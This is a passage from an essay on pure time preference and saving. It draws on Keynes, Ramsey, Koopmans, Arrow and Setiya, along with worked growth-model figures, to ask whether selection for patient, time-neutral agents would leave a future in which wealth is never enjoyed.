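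The remaining dispute is about a mild, steady preference for having good things sooner within one's own life. This preference need not involve a factual error or a broken plan, or harm anyone else. The argument from arbitrariness is a serious reason to give it up, but it depends on a premise that a well-informed person can deny. The dispute may also be narrower than it seems. Sullivan allows time-neutral people to take their emotions into account, so they can choose an earlier treat if waiting would make them miserable. They differ from mildly impatient people only when the earlier treat is still worse for them overall, even after counting the distress of waiting.

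Among the agents that selection might favor, the one with ordinary tastes and better self-control comes closest to what people would clearly endorse on reflection, especially if it also predicts the future more accurately. But selection for high saving would remove the disputed preference as well as the mistakes, because both lead people to spend sooner.

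## Would the value of present enjoyment be lost?

The economist John Maynard Keynes complained about one kind of patient person in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). His "purposive" man cares more about the remote results of his actions than about the actions themselves. He loves his cat only for its kittens, and the kittens only for theirs. He makes jam but always saves it for tomorrow. Keynes compares him to a tailor in Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* who comes to collect £2,000 from a professor, but agrees to wait another year when the professor offers him £4,000. The debt has been doubling this way for years, and the professor expects it to keep doubling until the tailor dies.

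Keynes did not object to saving for a purpose. He thought people would have to keep treating avarice as a virtue for at least another hundred years, because nothing else would lift them out of poverty. After that, he hoped they would see loving money for its own sake as an illness, and want money only for what it could help them enjoy.

The worry is that selection might lead to a world of such tailors, in which wealth grows forever and nobody uses it for anything good in itself. A world in which people spend a small share of their wealth is different, because someone who spends 1% of a billion has more to enjoy than someone who spends all of a million. But the tailor spends nothing, so he would be no better off if the debt tripled every year.

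### When does the waiting end?

A time-neutral investor who earns a constant return r lets its wealth and consumption grow at r/η. Its income is r for each unit of wealth, so the share of income it saves is

(r/η) / r = 1/η.

The rate of return cancels out, so the share of income the investor saves depends only on the curvature of its utility function, η. With an η of 2, it saves half. Keynes describes a fortune that grew this way. Britain's foreign investments earned about 6.5% a year, and their owners brought half of that home to enjoy and left the other half abroad to grow. Keynes estimated that every pound Francis Drake brought back in 1580 had become £100,000 by 1930. A fortune can therefore grow for centuries while its owners enjoy much of the income.

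With an η of 1, the formula has the investor save everything, which can't be the best plan because the investor never consumes anything. In fact, there is no best plan. At a return of 5%, compare a plan that spends 1% of wealth each year with one that spends 0.5%. The second starts with half as much consumption, catches up after about 138 years, and after about 275 has produced more total well-being, a lead it never loses. But a plan that spends 0.25% eventually overtakes it, and a plan that spends 0.125% overtakes that one. Any plan that spends something can be beaten by a thriftier one, but spending nothing is the worst plan of all. There is also no best plan when η is below 1, where the formula would have the investor save more than its whole income.

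The philosopher John Pollock illustrated the same difficulty in 1983 with a puzzle about when to drink a bottle of wine, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. Good wine usually improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Whatever date its owner picks, a later one would be better, yet never drinking it would be a waste.

Impatience doesn't always solve the puzzle. Suppose that each year the wine gains 5% of its original quality. Someone with a ρ of 3% should drink it after about 13 years, and someone with a ρ of 0.1% after 980 years. If the wine instead gained 5% of its current quality each year, both would wait forever. The risk of losing the wine can also give someone a reason to stop waiting. If the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each year, a time-neutral owner of the first wine should drink it after 80 years.

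An owner who faces no such risk can still pick a date that is good enough. A sensible time-neutral agent would see that the lack of a best date does not justify choosing the worst. But selection would favour the agents that chose the latest dates.

Donors face a practical version of the puzzle. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* describes a donor with no pure time preference who can always do more good by investing the money first, and so seems bound to keep investing forever. But good deeds can become more expensive while the money grows. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines investing $10 billion at 7% for a century, which would yield $8.68 trillion. The original $10 billion would save at least 1,818,000 lives today. If the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, and saving a life there cost $7.5 million, the $8.68 trillion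 would save only 1,157,000.

A time-neutral donor who believed these figures would give now. Bouchard was questioning Philip Trammell's case for patient giving. Trammell replied that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better, not that donors must wait a hundred years. On his argument, the reason to wait lasts only until patient donors manage a large share of the money meant for the recipients.

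### Ramsey's ceiling on enjoyment

Ramsey avoided endless postponement by assuming that well-being cannot rise without limit. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, he proposed that a nation minimize its total shortfall from bliss, the highest obtainable level of enjoyment. Well-being summed over an endless future may be infinite under every good plan, so the plans cannot be compared by their totals. But the shortfall can add up to a finite number if it shrinks fast enough.

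His rule for the best plan is

saving × u′(c) = B − u(c),

where B is bliss. Keynes gave him a simple way to explain it. Suppose a family saves £300 a year and considers spending £1 more. It would then need an extra 1/300 of a year to reach the same wealth, so everything that follows, including bliss, would come 1/300 of a year later. The extra pound is worth spending only if it brings more enjoyment than this delay costs.

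Ramsey's own example is a family with an income of £500. If it spends £200, it gets 3 units of enjoyment a year out of a possible 8. At that level of spending, another pound adds about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 × 1/60 equals the shortfall of 5, so the family should save £300. Ramsey admitted this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. But in his example the family reaches bliss at £5,000 a year and then has no reason to save more.

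The rule also gives the 1/η formula when η is above 1. Suppose η is 2, so that well-being is −1/c and bliss is zero. The shortfall is then 1/c and u′(c) is 1/c², so under the rule saving equals consumption. No finite income is enough to reach bliss in this case, but the family consumes half of its income along the way.

Whether future agents would have such a ceiling is uncertain. Keynes thought that people could soon satisfy the needs they feel regardless of what others have, but that the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable. Selection is a more serious problem, because in a growing economy it favours low curvature as well as patience, and a time-neutral agent with an η of 1 or less has no best plan. So the agents most likely to outgrow their rivals are also the most likely to keep putting off enjoyment.

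### How much saving is too much?

The economist Tjalling Koopmans found that a growing population can lead to endless postponement even when each person's well-being has a ceiling. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why. Suppose a society counts everyone's well-being equally and plans to run down its capital one day in a splurge. If its population grows by 1% a year, waiting another 70 years doubles the number of people who can take part. By that standard, waiting is always better, so the splurge never happens. A time-neutral program that expected to keep making copies of itself would have the same reason to keep waiting.

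Shiell proposes ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls. Nobody could then splurge, so nobody would save up to do so. Early generations would build up capital, and later ones would consume only as much as they could keep up indefinitely. A society of patient agents might well accept a contract to follow such a plan, but it would need a way to stop its members from saving more than the contract required.

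Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, gives two arguments against time neutrality. In the first, one generation can give up some of its income to provide a small gain to every later generation, for ever. Its loss is finite but infinitely many generations gain, so if every generation counts equally, it should always give up more, however much it has already given up. This argument depends on a future that never ends. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, reply that the problem disappears if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's well-being has an upper and a lower limit. We can then count everyone equally and give later people less weight only because they may never exist.

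Arrow's other argument does not depend on infinity. He cites estimates that η is 1.5 or less, which would require a time-neutral society to save at least two thirds of its income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the people doing the saving, and tentatively proposes a ρ of 1% instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) works out what a constant return of 5% would imply for the values that three economists used in studies of climate change: William Cline, Nordhaus (in 1994) and Stern. The last row applies the same formula, (r − ρ)/(ηr), to Arrow's proposal:

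| Values from | ρ | η | Share of income saved | Yearly growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% | 3.3% |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% | 2.0% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 4.9% |
| Arrow | 1% | 1.5 | 53% | 2.7% |

Under Stern's values, people at first consume only a thirtieth as much as they would under Nordhaus's, and they continue to consume less for about 117 years. After that they consume more, by a growing margin. So enjoyment isn't postponed forever, but several generations would live and die before the saving paid off.

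Arrow's proposal does not relieve the strain much, since people would still save more than half their income. His objection also has less force against a single agent that lives for thousands of years, because the agent that goes without is the one that benefits later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses a more general lesson from Koopmans, that it is foolish to adopt a principle such as time neutrality before checking its consequences. Here the consequences depend heavily on assuming that the return stays at 5% however much capital people build.

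### When patience brings more to enjoy

Suppose instead that the return falls as capital grows. Let output be k^(1/3), where k is capital, so that capital earns a third of income. Five percent of the capital wears out each year, and neither population nor technology grows. As in Becker's steady state, saving stops when the return after wear and tear equals ρ:

(1/3)k^(−2/3) − 0.05 = ρ

Whatever output is left after replacing worn-out capital is available to enjoy.

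| Return after wear and tear | Capital | Output | Replacement | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.5 | 2.04 | 0.43 | 1.62 |
| 0.5% | 14.9 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 1.72 |
| 0% | 17.2 | 2.58 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| −1% | 24.1 | 2.89 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| −3.3% | 89.4 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0 |

Lowering ρ from 3% to 0.5% raises steady consumption by about 6%, from 1.62 to 1.72. The more patient society saves a larger share of its output but still has more to enjoy every year.

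People have to consume less first. If they cut their consumption by 7%, to 1.50, they need about 37 years to build the extra capital, then another 43 years of higher consumption to make up for what they went without. Anyone who is already old when the saving starts will lose by it, but their grandchildren will probably gain. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model with limited resources, where very patient agents prioritize investment until capital reaches its maximum, then consume at a steady level forever. Extremely impatient agents in that model stop investing and quickly run down their capital.

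Consumption is highest when the return is zero, a point economists call the golden rule. Beyond it, replacing the extra capital uses up more than that capital produces. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* states the general result that if a society's capital stays above the golden rule in the long run, another plan would give at least as much consumption at every date and more at some. Judges could therefore condemn such saving without deciding how to weigh the present against the future, because it doesn't benefit anyone's consumption at any date.

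The last row describes a society of pure accumulators. It has more than ten times the capital and over twice the output of the impatient society, and it uses all of that output to replace capital that wears out.

Koopmans found that zero, or time neutrality, is the lowest rate of time preference (ρ) for which a best plan exists in this model. Selection could push ρ below zero, and then the falling return would no longer protect agents from putting off enjoyment for ever. Full automation might remove that protection even if ρ is zero, if Trammell and Patel are right that the return would stay high. If Albrecht is right that it would fall, the patient society in the table is a better guide to what would happen.

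### What is good about favouring the present?

More consumption would not reassure someone who thinks patient agents would enjoy it less. The philosopher Kieran Setiya describes a way of living in the present that such agents might seem to lack. He distinguishes activities that aim at an endpoint, such as writing a paper or walking to work, from those that don't, such as going for a walk or thinking about philosophy. He says in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* that nobody completes the project of spending time with friends. A review of his book *Midlife* quotes him as saying that activities of the second kind are "fully realized in the present".

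Setiya thinks a life devoted to projects defeats itself, because each success removes something good from it. Kauppinen's *Against Seizing the Day* quotes Setiya's comparison of such a life to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". The purposive man has an extreme form of this problem, because he never even reaches the success.

Kauppinen doubts that such activities can make a life meaningful. Someone who gave up every project to go for walks and spend time with friends would have little to be proud of, and might find the thought of doing this until death rather bleak. The activity also can't always be separated from the goal. For example, to enjoy working on a philosophical problem, you have to care about solving it. Kauppinen finds more meaning in projects that build on earlier ones, and in commitments such as raising a child or governing a country, which have no set endpoint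 but still require people to look ahead.

This is a good objection to living only for the moment. But Kauppinen's test for meaning is whether a life deserves attitudes such as pride and admiration, and an evening with friends can be good without deserving either. A good life and a patient society probably both have room for activities that deserve admiration and for ones that are simply enjoyable.

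Setiya's argument also gives no reason to prefer this evening with friends to a better one next month. Time-neutral people can enjoy both for their own sake. They give the present its full weight and later moments the same weight. An impatient person gives later moments less weight, and the purposive man, who loves the kittens instead of the cat, neglects the present.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Someone with a ρ of 3% and 50 years to live gives this year about 3.8% of the total weight she gives to her life. A time-neutral person with 50 years to live gives it 2%, and one who expects to live a million years gives it almost none. The person with a million years will therefore give up a small pleasure now in nearly every case where doing so brings lasting gains. She will still choose present enjoyment when it takes little away from the future, as is often true of a walk or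 a conversation. In a fierce competition, though, an agent might lose some of its lead by taking even an hour's walk.

Time neutrality might also take something away from enjoyment itself. Rae noticed that a pleasure within reach rouses people in a way that a distant one doesn't. Perhaps a time-neutral person would look at a meal on the table as calmly as at one planned for next year. But someone can feel more eager for the near meal without choosing it over a better one later. She can be excited on the morning of a holiday without wishing she had taken a worse one a month earlier. And a person absorbed in music isn't comparing this hour with any other. She does that when she plans, which is when time neutrality applies.

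Ramsey may have combined the two attitudes. In a talk to friends at Cambridge, quoted by Arrow, he said that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, so that its distant end counted for almost nothing. He added that the present is not "less valuable because the future is blank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was describing his personal attitude in the talk and a nation's duty in his paper on saving. If so, he could personally care more about the present without letting that decide how much later people should have.

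People's excitement about a nearer pleasure may be hard to separate from their choice of it, since the excitement is one reason they choose it. Training someone to be time-neutral might therefore dull the excitement too. A developer might be able to build an agent that was time-neutral but still felt this excitement, but competition would give the developer no reason to include it unless it helped the agent succeed.

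### Three societies

When well-informed people alive today compare equally rich futures, their verdict should depend on which kind of agent has won.

In a society of time-neutral agents who live off their returns, with a return of 5% and an η of 2, people would spend half their income and their consumption would double about every 28 years. Most judges would probably see the change to such a society as correcting a mistake, at least where impatience harms other people or upsets a person's own plans. Those who value a mild preference for the near future within their own lives might still miss it. The loss would be small if these agents could look forward to dinner as we do, and larger if they had lost all eagerness.

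That verdict would change if the agents stopped spending, perhaps because competition had lowered their η to 1 or less, or because some rival was always close enough to make spending dangerous. It would also change if the agents had no experiences, because most judges would then see no enjoyment in that future. An agent can buy things and follow a time-neutral plan without feeling anything.

A society of people with ordinary tastes and better self-control should be the easiest to approve of. Judges who already wish they had more self-control would find most of what they want there, and would miss little except perhaps some spontaneity.

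They would be less happy if the self-control came from outside. Heirs bound by a trust they cannot break may be carrying out a dead person's plan while wishing to do something else. It also matters whether these people apply their mild impatience only to their own pleasures or also to the well-being of people who live later.

This society may also be hard to preserve. With a ρ of 1% and an η of 1, its members' wealth grows by 4% a year when the return is 5%. The wealth of accumulators who reinvest everything grows by 5%, so if they start with 1% of the combined wealth, they hold half after about 460 years. Judges who approved of this society would therefore have to ask what could stop selection from replacing it.

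A future of accumulators who never spend would rank worst under almost any starting view. Someone who cares about pleasure, or about friendship, knowledge or beauty for its own sake, would find the wealth unused. Even Ramsey, who condemned discounting more firmly than most, wanted people to save so that somebody could reach bliss. The judges could completely reject their own impatience and still regard this future as a loss, because the accumulators give up enjoyment at every date, not just in the present.

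The best defense of accumulators is that they might enjoy the work. Accumulating has no endpoint, so an agent could find it complete in itself, as Setiya describes a walk. If running factories, doing research and exploring new worlds gave these agents rich and happy lives, the judges should count that, even if nobody ever bought anything for pleasure. But selection would preserve this enjoyment only as long as it didn't slow the agents' growth, and an agent that cared only about the size of its fortune would not have this enjoyment at all.

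Judges should also ask whether the agents are really accumulators or are planners waiting for a safe time to spend. A sincere plan to spend later makes the future more hopeful, but it may fail. If the chance of destruction is 0.1% a year, a planner that intends to wait a thousand years has only a 37% chance of surviving to enjoy its wealth. If the disaster comes first, the planner, like the tailor with his £4,000, will have had no use of it.
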